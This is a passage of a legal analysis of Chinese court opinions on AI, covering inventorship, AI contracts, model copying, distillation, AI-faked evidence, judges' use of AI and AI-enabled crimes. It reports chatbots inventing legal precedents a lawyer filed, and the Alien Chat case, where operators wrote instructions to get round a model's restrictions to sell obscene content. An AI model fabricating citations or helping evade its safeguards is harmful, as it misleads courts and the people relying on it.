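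Suppose Shao, a chemist at a drug company in Tianjin, wants a compound that blocks an enzyme involved in gout. She describes the enzyme to a commercial AI model, which returns a ranked list of 200 new compounds.

If Shao sends the first compound to a laboratory and it works, she is probably not its inventor. She chose the goal and arranged a test, but the model supplied the compound's structure, which is what makes it new.

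Suppose she rejects the first thirty compounds because they share a group of atoms that tends to damage the liver, then replaces a side chain on the 31st so that the body can absorb it. She then has a much better claim, because part of the final structure is her work.

The difficult case is in between, where she picks compound 31 for a good reason but doesn't change it. Her company would argue that finding one useful compound among 200 took insight. A sceptical judge could reply that she only recognised an invention the model had already made. The fairest approach is probably to ask whether most ordinary chemists with the same list would have chosen the same compound, which would make her choice routine.

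Shao may also have invented something narrower than the compound. If her tests show that the compound works only in a slow-release tablet, and she designs that tablet, she can be named as the tablet's inventor even if nobody can be named as the compound's.

The engineers who built the commercial model have no claim, since they had never heard of her enzyme. But if her colleague Niu had trained a model for this project and designed the scoring method that led it to the new structure, Niu could reasonably claim to be a co-inventor. The two might well end up in court against each other, because their employer normally owns the patent but has to reward the inventors. The default minimum is 4,000 yuan (about $560) per invention patent, plus a share of what the patent earns.

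Shao should therefore keep the model's original list, her reasons for rejecting compounds and a record of each change. Claimants who sought copyright in AI-generated pictures lost because they lacked similar records.

### When no human contributed enough

The Opinions describe when a human counts as the inventor. According to Chambers, the guidelines require the inventor to be a natural person, and applicants may not list an AI system's name.

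Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, has filed patent applications around the world naming his AI system DABUS as the inventor. ipfray's *China’s top court reinforces human-inventor rule* reports that the Chinese patent office rejected his application and upheld the rejection on re-examination. His challenge is pending in the Beijing Intellectual Property Court. He will almost certainly lose, because his case depends on the invention having no human inventor.

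In December 2024 the patent office published trial guidance on AI-related applications that distinguishes "AI-assisted" inventions, to which a person made a substantive contribution, from "AI-generated" ones, to which nobody did. According to the accompanying questions and answers, an AI system cannot own intellectual property because it is not a legal person. The system's owner therefore cannot acquire such rights from it.

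If Shao simply sent off the first compound, her company may have nothing to patent. It could keep the compound secret while developing the drug, but any competent laboratory could analyse the tablet once it was on sale. A secret manufacturing method would be easier to protect, because nobody can work it out from the product.

The company will be tempted to name Shao anyway. Examiners do not normally investigate who made an invention, and a rival would struggle to prove that she didn't without her records. Since 2024 a rival has been able to challenge a patent on the ground that the applicant acted in bad faith, and knowingly naming a false inventor might count as bad faith. Even so, the rule will probably disadvantage honest applicants more than dishonest ones.

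ipfray expects future lawsuits to test how much human contribution is enough. Judges will get little help from legislation, because Chinese statutes do not define an AI-assisted invention, as Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026) points out.

### Whether the developer delivered what it promised

Chinese courts concluded 10,402 technology-contract cases at first instance in 2025, compared with 1,079 trade-secret cases, according to Mondaq's *SPC released guiding cases on boosting judicial IP protection for technological innovation*. Han Kun lists disputes over custom-built models, data licences and rented computing power as typical AI disputes.

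People's Court Daily reports only that the Opinions' provision on technology contracts covers performance and liability for breach. The Civil Code contains the rules for deciding such cases.

Suppose a textile mill in Shaoxing agrees to pay 2 million yuan (about $280,000) for a model that finds flaws in cloth. In the contract, the developer promises "industry-leading accuracy". The model finds 96 per cent of flaws in the developer's office but only 83 per cent in the mill, so the mill refuses to pay the last 800,000 yuan.

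The judge would first work out what the developer had promised. "Industry-leading" means very little by itself, but the tender, the emails and the sales demonstration may contain a specific figure. If they don't, the judge would apply national and industry standards under Article 511 of the Code, then the usual standard or one that suits the purpose of the contract. A model that catches 83 per cent of flaws does not serve the mill's purpose, because the mill bought it to replace inspectors who catch 90 per cent.

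The next step is to measure the model's performance fairly. AI results vary with the light, the cloth and sometimes from one run to the next, so a few missed flaws prove nothing. If both sides agree on a random sample containing 1,000 flaws and the model finds 830, chance might explain a difference of two or three percentage points, but not the gap between 83% and 96%.

The mill may have caused the gap itself. If it promised 20,000 training photographs but supplied 500, or changed its lamps after the developer tested the cameras, the developer has a good defence, because the Code requires a customer to supply the agreed materials and cooperate.

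The developer might also argue that the project failed because of a technical difficulty that the parties could not overcome. Article 858 allows this defence for contracts to develop new technology, and the parties then share the loss reasonably unless their contract provides otherwise. A developer that sees failure coming and says nothing is liable for the extra loss. The defence suits a research project but is much weaker for a company that installed a standard product and called it custom-built.

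If retraining the model on the mill's own cloth can raise the figure to 91 per cent, the sensible result is for the developer to retrain it and the mill to pay, less a deduction for the delay. The parties could have avoided most of the argument by specifying the test images, the pass mark and the number of runs in the contract, and agreeing to repeat the test after every update.

They should also have agreed who owns the result. Under Article 859, a developer can patent what it invents on commission unless the law or the contract provides otherwise, though the customer may also use the patented invention. The article does not specify whether the customer has to pay for that use, so the contract should settle this too. An employee's former employer may also have a claim. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation on technology contracts counts software as a technical result, and generally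 treats development work as done for the former employer if someone continues it within a year of leaving and it relates to the old job. If an engineer quits the developer in March and finishes a similar cloth-inspection model for a rival in October, the developer may own that model.

Many business contracts send disputes to arbitrators, but the Opinions instruct only courts. Even in arbitration, the mill would need a court's help to stop the developer from overwriting the disputed version of the model with an update. Han Kun notes that evidence in AI disputes is easily lost, and that the old Arbitration Law had no clear procedure for preserving it. The revised law, in force since 1 March 2026, improves that procedure, allows orders requiring a party to act or to stop acting, and requires courts to handle applications promptly.

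### The copied manga filter

The last provision in this part covers the use of data. Sun says it protects interests in data, and that the part as a whole extends copyright, trade-secret and competition rules to the AI industry. Article 2 of the Opinions also directs courts to explore ways to protect new kinds of rights. The best guide to what this could mean is a case the Supreme People's Court listed a year earlier among its typical unfair-competition cases of 2025.

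On 15 June 2020 a video app launched a filter that turned users' faces into manga characters in real time. On 4 August a rival launched a "girl manga" filter that produced almost identical pictures. The published summary gives only partial names for the companies, but National Law Review's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* (2025) takes them to be Douyin and Yiruike. Douyin sued, claiming that Yiruike had copied the structure and parameters of Douyin's model.

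On appeal, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court considered whether Yiruike was likely to have had access to Douyin's model, how closely the two models matched, and what evidence Yiruike had of its own research. The court found it highly probable that Yiruike had directly used the structure and parameters of Douyin's model. Yiruike could not show otherwise, so the court ruled against it on that point.

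Matching parameters are stronger evidence of copying than a matching structure. Many companies build models with the same published structure, but training normally starts from random numbers, so two teams working separately would not arrive at the same parameters.

Douyin had paid for hand-drawn training pictures and computing power, and the finished model brought it users and income. The court held that this advantage was a "competitive interest", which the law protects against unfair methods even though nobody owns it as property. Yiruike had avoided the cost of drawing and training, then used the copy to compete for the same users within weeks. The court held that this violated the business ethics of the AI industry and Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause for unfair conduct that no specific rule covers.

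Copyright would have been hard to apply because it protects human expression, and the model's parameters were calculated by a training process. The manga style was not protected either, and each picture showed a different user's face. Trade-secret law would have required Douyin to show that it had kept the model secret, which is difficult if the model runs on millions of users' phones.

Douyin had asked for an order to stop the copying, a remedy for its effects and more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000). The first court ruled in Douyin's favour, and the appeal court upheld the judgment. The published summary does not give the amount awarded.

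*人工智能3.0* (2025), a collection on AI from the law firm Zhong Lun, calls the case the first in China over unauthorised use of another company's model structure and parameters. The ruling gives developers a limited remedy where they might have had none. Douyin had to prove that it was losing users to an unfair competitor, so it would have had a much weaker claim against a student who extracted the same parameters for a thesis.

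A company that keeps its model on its own servers may do better with trade-secret law. Two other cases on the same list suggest how, though neither involved AI. In one, employees of a compressor maker set up a competing business and used the maker's design data and accompanying software. The Supreme People's Court treated the data and software as inseparable and awarded more than 166 million yuan (about $23 million). A model's parameters and the code that runs them are similarly tied together. In the other case, which concerned a method for purifying a protein, the court held that a complete process could be secret even if some of its steps were publicly known. An AI laboratory could make the same argument for a training recipe that combines published techniques in an unpublished order.

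### Scraping a competitor's website

Since October 2025, the Anti-Unfair Competition Law has also had a specific rule on data. A business may not obtain or use another business's lawfully held data through improper means, such as fraud or bypassing technical protections, if this harms the other business and disrupts competition. The manga ruling would still matter in deciding what counts as harm.

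Suppose a start-up trains a chatbot on restaurant reviews from a large review site. If it opened thousands of fake accounts to get past the site's limits, it would face a serious risk of liability. If it slowly copied pages that anyone could read, the site would have to show some other impropriety, and a ban on AI training in its terms of use might not be enough.

The finished product also matters. According to press reports at the time, a Shanghai court ordered Baidu in 2016 to pay the review site Dianping 3 million yuan for showing Dianping's reviews at length in Baidu's map service, where users could read them without visiting Dianping. A chatbot that reproduces reviews for people choosing a restaurant does similar damage, but one that only learned from them how people describe food does not replace the site.

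Judges should be careful here, because the site did not write the reviews. A broad right over them would mostly benefit large platforms, which already hold the most data, but under Article 2 of the Opinions, courts should protect smaller firms equally. The reviewers may also have their own copyright or personal data claims.

### Training on another model's answers

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model without seeing its parameters. In distillation, the developer sends the competitor's model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to press reports in January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

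Much of the reasoning in the manga ruling also applies to distillation, although the ruling does not cover it directly because Yiruike had copied the model itself. A developer who distils another's model saves the cost of producing good training material and may sell a cheaper substitute to the same customers.

In its defence, the developer paid for the answers, and learning from a competitor's product is usually lawful. It is also doubtful whether an answer the model generates for a customer is data that the provider "holds". If the provider's terms forbid training on its output, breach of contract is the simpler claim, at least against the customer who accepted them. An open licence that allows distillation would normally defeat both claims.

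Proof would be harder than in Douyin's case. The new model has its own parameters and perhaps a different structure, so comparing the two models shows little. If the new model's answers give a competitor's name as its own, that is suspicious, but it could result from training on chatbot conversations posted online. The provider's best evidence is probably its own logs, which might show, for example, 5,000 accounts sending systematic questions day and night from one company's network. If those accounts used false names to evade a usage limit, a judge could find the method improper without deciding whether distillation itself is unfair.

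## AI in court filings, evidence and judging

In 2025 a lawyer surnamed Yang represented the claimant in a Beijing lawsuit over shares that one person held on behalf of another. Yang gave the Tongzhou district court several supporting precedents without checking them, and an AI system had invented them. Southern Metropolis Daily reports that the court sternly criticised Yang in its judgment. The Supreme People's Court has since put the case in the People's Court Case Database.

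Si Yanli of the court's Research Office said in September 2026 that Chinese courts had found many invented cases in filings. The problem is worldwide, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) cites a Paris researcher's database with an estimated 712 court decisions about hallucinated content, about 90 per cent of them from 2025. The count includes only cases in which a judge noticed the problem and wrote about it.

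### What to check and what to disclose

Under the Opinions, anyone who uses AI to generate a pleading, a report on similar cases or another court document must check before filing it that the laws, judicial interpretations and cases in it are real and accurate. When they file it, they must tell the court that they used AI. They remain responsible for the contents, and Si said that neither "AI hallucination" nor "technology neutrality" is an excuse. Baidu had unsuccessfully argued technology neutrality in Nanjing.

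Yang should have found each judgment in an official source, read the relevant passage and compared it with the claim in the filing. Confirming that a case number exists is not enough, because a chatbot can attach a real number to the wrong dispute or report the opposite of what a real ruling decided.

Checking a cited case is easy if it is in the People's Court Case Database, which the public can search. Ordinary judgments are harder to check because Chinese courts now publish fewer than in 2020. A lawyer who cannot find a judgment should leave it out or attach a copy from someone who took part in the case.

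The disclosure duty applies to material that AI generated. A lawyer who asks a chatbot to draft a complaint clearly has to disclose that, but one who uses software to correct typing errors probably does not. It is less clear whether the duty covers translations and summaries. A sensible lawyer would disclose both, since a mistake in either could mislead the judge. The disclosure could be a single sentence naming the document and the tool.

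Disclosure will be hard to enforce. Si described fines and detention for forged evidence and sham lawsuits, but named no separate penalty for a lawyer who doesn't disclose using AI if the filing has no errors. Disclosure also invites the other side to look for mistakes. So some lawyers will stay silent, much as Yang did, and the judge will learn that they used AI only if it made an error.

People without lawyers have the same duties. Suppose a cleaner uses a free chatbot to write a claim for unpaid wages, and it cites a repealed law. She is responsible for the mistake, but a judge should simply correct it, because she had no training to make her suspicious. A chatbot may be the only legal help she can afford. Criticizing her as Yang was criticized would be inappropriate, and fining her would be even more so.

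### Forged evidence and sham lawsuits

Yang carelessly cited an invented precedent, which is different from forging evidence about the facts. For forgery, the Opinions refer judges to Article 114 of the Civil Procedure Law. A judge can fine an individual up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and an organisation up to 1 million yuan, and can order up to 15 days' detention for the people responsible. Prosecutors can bring charges if the conduct is a crime. The rule also covers people outside the lawsuit, such as a litigant's friend who makes the fake evidence.

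If a party uses AI to fabricate the facts of a case, the court should dismiss the claim and can impose the same kinds of penalty. Si listed several methods:

- deleting or altering the label that marks content as AI-generated
- giving the system particular instructions to obtain the desired output
- showing the court only selected results
- interfering with the system through adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a model fail

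The list directly affects people who sue AI companies, because they often have to reproduce the harmful output for the court. If Luo, the illustrator, uploaded her own drawing before testing the image generator and cut that step from the screen recording, she would be manufacturing an infringement. If she showed only the pictures that resembled her fox and hid the rest, a judge might not call the lawsuit a sham, but would have good reason to distrust her other evidence.

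The crime of sham litigation carries up to three years in prison, or three to seven years in serious cases. It generally applies only when someone invents both a legal relationship and a dispute. A person who forges one document to strengthen a genuine claim normally does not commit this offence, but can still face a fine and detention. This is sometimes hard on the other party, because the forged document can be just as effective when the dispute is real.

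### Four kinds of digital evidence

China.org.cn, a state news site, reports that the Opinions set standards for reviewing electronic data, big-data reports and blockchain records, and regulate the use of AI-generated content as evidence. Existing procedural rules and legal scholarship give judges much of what they need to apply those standards.

**Electronic data** includes chat messages, sound files and the event log of a car like Gao's. Under the court's general rules on civil evidence, the judge considers whether the device worked properly, whether the file is complete, and how people stored and extracted it. A log the car recorded automatically is more reliable than a summary the carmaker prepared after Tang sued. The judge cannot rely on a doubtful recording or file alone.

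**Blockchain records** help show whether a file has changed. A party calculates a hash, a short string of characters that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the file, and stores it on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to rewrite. If the hash still matches at trial, the file is almost certainly unchanged. Xie Dengke (2022), a law professor at Jilin University, argues in *电子数据的技术性鉴真* that such techniques establish only the formal authenticity of electronic data and cannot guarantee that its content is true. If someone makes a fake video on Monday and records its hash on Tuesday, a match shows only that the video has not changed since Tuesday. The Supreme People's Court's 2021 rules on online litigation therefore let a party challenge whether data was true before it was stored on the blockchain.

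**Big-data reports** draw conclusions from a large set of records. Wu, the hotel customer, might submit an analysis of a million bookings showing that regular customers pay 8 per cent more on average. Liu Pinxin, a law professor at Renmin University, proposes in *论大数据证据* that Chinese courts treat such reports as expert opinions. The judge would ask whether the data as a whole is authentic, then whether the algorithm is credible. Liu also wants judges to distinguish a pattern in the whole dataset from its link to the particular case. Wu's report could show that the app discriminates without showing that it overcharged her that night.

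AI-generated content can prove what an AI system generated. Li Xiaoliang's screenshot was good evidence that Baidu's system had generated a criminal accusation against him, but poor evidence that the accusation was true. AI-enhanced images need similar care, because software that sharpens a blurred picture of a number plate may add digits that were never visible in the original. The judge should therefore ask for the original too.

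The Guangzhou Internet Court was right to be cautious about the detection report on Shi's illustration. Suppose a tool correctly classifies 95 per cent of real recordings and 95 per cent of fakes, and 50 out of 1,000 recordings are fake. It will flag about 48 of the fakes and about 48 of the 950 real ones, so about half the recordings it flags will be real. Fakes may be much more common among recordings that people dispute in court, which would make that share smaller, but nobody knows by how much.

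### Article 17 and the experts

Few district judges can evaluate such a tool without help. Article 17 requires them to guide the parties in producing their evidence fully and on time. People's Court Daily lists four kinds of helper for technical questions, and general procedural law gives each a different role.

| Helper | Who brings them in | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Lay assessor | The court | Sits beside the judges and votes on the facts |
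| Forensic examiner | The parties agree on one, or the court appoints one | Tests the evidence and writes an opinion |
| Expert assistant | A party, with the court's permission | Explains technical points and challenges the examiner's opinion |
| Technical investigator | The court | Advises the judges and helps them ask the right questions |

The duty to guide should help people like Wu most. A judge can tell her that screenshots of two prices may not be enough, and that she can ask for the company's pricing records. The judge should not design her case for her, because the company is entitled to a neutral court. Guidance does not shift the burden of proof. Copyright cases are the only ones in which the Opinions expressly require the developer to support its denial with evidence about its training data.

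The use of technical investigators can be unfair to the parties. Chinese courts first used them in intellectual property cases, and under the 2019 rules for those cases their written opinions stay within the court. A party may therefore lose because of a technical mistake it had no chance to correct. A judge who plans to rely on an investigator's point should raise it at the hearing, so that both sides' experts can answer.

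### A voice on a phone

Suppose Jin sues Tian in Nanjing to recover 300,000 yuan (about $42,000) that Jin says was a loan. Jin has a bank record of the transfer and a 40-second recording of what sounds like Tian promising to repay the money by June. Tian says the money was Jin's share of a failed investment and that Jin cloned Tian's voice from old WeChat messages.

Jin has to prove there was a loan. The bank record helps, but it shows only that the money moved. Tian should produce something to support the claim that it was an investment, such as a draft agreement or messages about the business. If Tian does, Jin needs more evidence than the transfer, and the recording becomes the key evidence.

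The judge should explain this under Article 17 and ask Jin for the original file and the phone that recorded it, because a copy forwarded through a messaging app may have lost its metadata and some of its sound quality. The judge should also ask Tian for specific reasons to doubt the recording, such as that Tian was on a flight at the recorded time or that the voice uses a nickname Tian never uses. The general objection that AI can fake anything applies to every recording, so accepting it would make them all useless as evidence.

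If the doubt is serious, Jin should apply for a forensic examination and pay the fee in advance, since Jin has to prove the loan. A party who refuses to do so without good reason risks losing on that point. The examiner would look for joins in the sound, compare the background noise from one second to the next, check how the phone saved the file, and compare the voice with a fresh sample from Tian. If Tian refused to provide a sample, the judge could hold that against Tian.

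The examiner may well report "no sign of synthesis", which is weaker than a finding that the recording is genuine. Tian can bring an expert assistant to ask which voice generators the examiner's software can recognise. If its makers last updated it in 2024 and the recording dates from 2027, the result means very little. If Tian objects to the opinion, the examiner has to attend and answer questions, and the court cannot use the opinion if the examiner refuses.

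Suppose the experts cannot agree. Jin has to show that the loan is highly probable, while Tian only has to leave it in doubt. If Jin also has a message from the following day in which Tian asks for "two more months", Jin should probably win, because the message and the transfer support the recording. With no further evidence, Jin should probably lose, even if Jin is telling the truth. Lenders in 2027 would do better to get a signed agreement than a recording.

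If the examiner proves that Jin made the recording with AI, the penalties in Article 114 apply. If Jin did lend the money and forged the recording after losing the written agreement, the forgery is probably not sham litigation, but it has ruined a good claim. If Jin also invented the loan, prosecutors could charge Jin with sham litigation. Tian takes a risk too, because anyone who deliberately tells the court that a genuine recording is fake can be fined for making a false statement.

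### What judges may do with AI

The court's separate 2022 opinions on AI in the courts' own work allow judges to use AI output only for reference. However advanced the technology becomes, judges must decide cases themselves and remain responsible for their decisions. Users can decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

Courts may use AI to sort electronic files, transcribe hearings, recommend statutes and similar cases, and help review evidence and draft documents. AI may also warn court managers when a proposed judgment departs from the usual result. The 2022 opinions aimed for a fairly complete AI system for the courts by 2025 that would noticeably reduce judges' routine work, and a more advanced one by 2030.

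In November 2026 the court's president, Zhang Jun, chaired two meetings on new draft opinions about AI-assisted judging. According to the court's account of the meetings, some intermediate and basic courts are already testing a system based on the court's own model, which it trained on laws, judicial interpretations, policy documents and a large number of cases. The system runs inside the courts' internal network and includes the case database and the Court Answers Platform. Participants said this would reduce contamination from unreliable information, and a judge using the system does have less reason to consult the kind of public chatbot that misled Yang.

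The participants agreed that judges must lead, with technology assisting them. They also prioritized the quality of judgments over speed and opposed rushing ahead for publicity or to be first. The last warning was probably necessary because local courts like to show results.

### How far the tools have spread

The pressure to use AI comes mainly from the number of cases. Chinese courts accepted 37.486 million cases in 2025, up 10.8 per cent from 2024, and concluded 36.2 million, up 8.9 per cent, according to a draft of the Supreme People's Court's March 2026 work report.

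National coverage is still uneven. The central system is a pilot, but several places have built their own. According to press reports at the time, the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court launched a system in June 2024 that helps judges from the filing of a case to the drafting of the judgment. Shanghai's courts began in 2023 with software that warns of flaws in how cases are handled. A Shanghai procurement document describes the next step, a 12-month project to provide AI assistance in the city's high, intermediate and basic courts. One planned tool would extract the main elements of a case and let the judge edit them.

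Prisons and courts in Sichuan use a digital system for decisions on reduced sentences, parole and temporary release. Feng An, an official on the province's political-legal committee, said at an exhibition in June 2026 that the system had shortened these cases and cut requests for missing paperwork, according to Legal Daily. He was promoting the province's work, and shorter cases and fewer paperwork requests would not show whether the decisions were better.

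### The objections

At the November meetings, participants worried about how the tools would affect judges. One said the tools demanded more ability from judges, and another raised the training of younger staff. A judge who has read thousands of files can see when a machine's summary leaves out an important letter, but a trainee who has always started from the summary may not. Courts could therefore become less able to supervise the tools as they come to depend on them.

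The rule that a judge must make the decision is also hard to enforce. A judge with eleven judgments to finish by Friday could read an AI system's fluent draft of each and sign them all without reading the files. Every decision would formally be the judge's own, but the judge would have seen only the facts and arguments included in the drafts. Holding the judge responsible for mistakes helps only if someone discovers them, and a losing party will seldom know that AI was involved.

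The court requires more disclosure of AI use from litigants than from judges. The Opinions require Yang to disclose the use of AI in a filing. The 2022 opinions require AI tools to be explainable, testable and clear about their limits, but they don't require a judge to tell the parties that AI drafted part of the judgment. The new Opinions should add that duty, at least where AI has summarised disputed evidence or proposed a result, because a party can hardly appeal against an omission in a summary they haven't been told about.

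Warnings about unusual judgments can catch bias or corruption and help people in different cities receive similar treatment. But they compare a judgment with earlier ones, some of which may have been wrong. The Beijing Internet Court's ruling in Yin's voice case departed from earlier practice because nobody had decided such a case before. A cautious judge who received a warning might have written a safer but worse judgment.

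Several officials at the meetings wanted a firmer draft. They proposed a separate chapter on red lines and prohibited uses, ethical testing before a system is used, monitoring while it runs and an objective evaluation afterwards. Another participant wanted the drafters to consult more front-line judges. That suggestion deserves particular attention because those judges will know which drafts people read.

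### Crimes committed with AI

Article 20 deals with people who use AI to commit crimes. The judicial committee asked for it because the draft mentioned criminal punishment only in the general principles, and members wanted a clearer message. People's Court Daily says the article covers offences including fraud, insult, defamation and infringing citizens' personal information, as well as harm caused by evading driver monitoring.

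Since the article creates no offence, prosecutors have to prove every element of an existing crime. Suppose a man clones a student's voice, phones her grandmother and obtains 40,000 yuan by claiming that the student has been arrested. This is fraud, and under the existing rules on telephone and online fraud, obtaining that amount is punishable by three to ten years in prison. The cloned voice is the means of deception, and prosecutors would charge the same crime if he had imitated her voice himself.

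Defamation is less straightforward. The offence requires someone to invent facts deliberately, and the circumstances must be serious. They count as serious if at least 5,000 people view the post or 500 forward it. Victims normally have to bring the prosecution themselves unless the post seriously harms public order or the national interest. Someone humiliated by a fake video may therefore have to identify an anonymous account and prove who made the video, although a court can ask the police for help with evidence. Zhou Jiahai, head of the Research Office, said in March 2026 that in AI cases of this kind the facts were hard to establish and the chains of responsibility were long.

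Those chains matter most when prosecutors consider charging the company behind the tool. Carelessness can make a provider liable in civil cases under Article 3, but these crimes generally require intent, so a company whose voice generator the fraudster used is not guilty merely because its filters were poor. If its managers knew that he was defrauding people and kept supplying him, prosecutors could charge them with assisting online crime, which carries up to three years in prison.

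One prosecution has already tested how far a provider's responsibility extends. In September 2025, according to press reports at the time, a Shanghai court sentenced two people behind the AI companion app Alien Chat for producing obscene material for profit, one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months. Users had typed their own messages, but the court found that the defendants had written instructions to get around the underlying model's restrictions. Merits & Tree describes the case as the first in China in which an AI service provider received a prison sentence over pornography, and dates the appeal hearing to January 2026.

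The appeal raises a difficult question about who "produces" a conversation. The defendants never saw most of the chats, and each user chose what to ask for. But if the defendants deliberately removed the restrictions to sell sexual content, they did more than provide a neutral tool. A company that tried to block such chats and sometimes failed would have a much better defence, supported by Article 2 of the Opinions, which requires caution towards innovative conduct.

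Prosecutors have also used the ordinary copyright offence. According to Merits & Tree's May 2026 digest, the Beijing High People's Court has publicised a criminal case of copyright infringement committed with a generative model. The offence requires a profit motive and either a large enough gain or another serious circumstance. Peng's innocent order of fox cups would therefore remain a civil matter. A factory could face prosecution if it knowingly used AI to make slight variations of popular illustrations and sold them in bulk.
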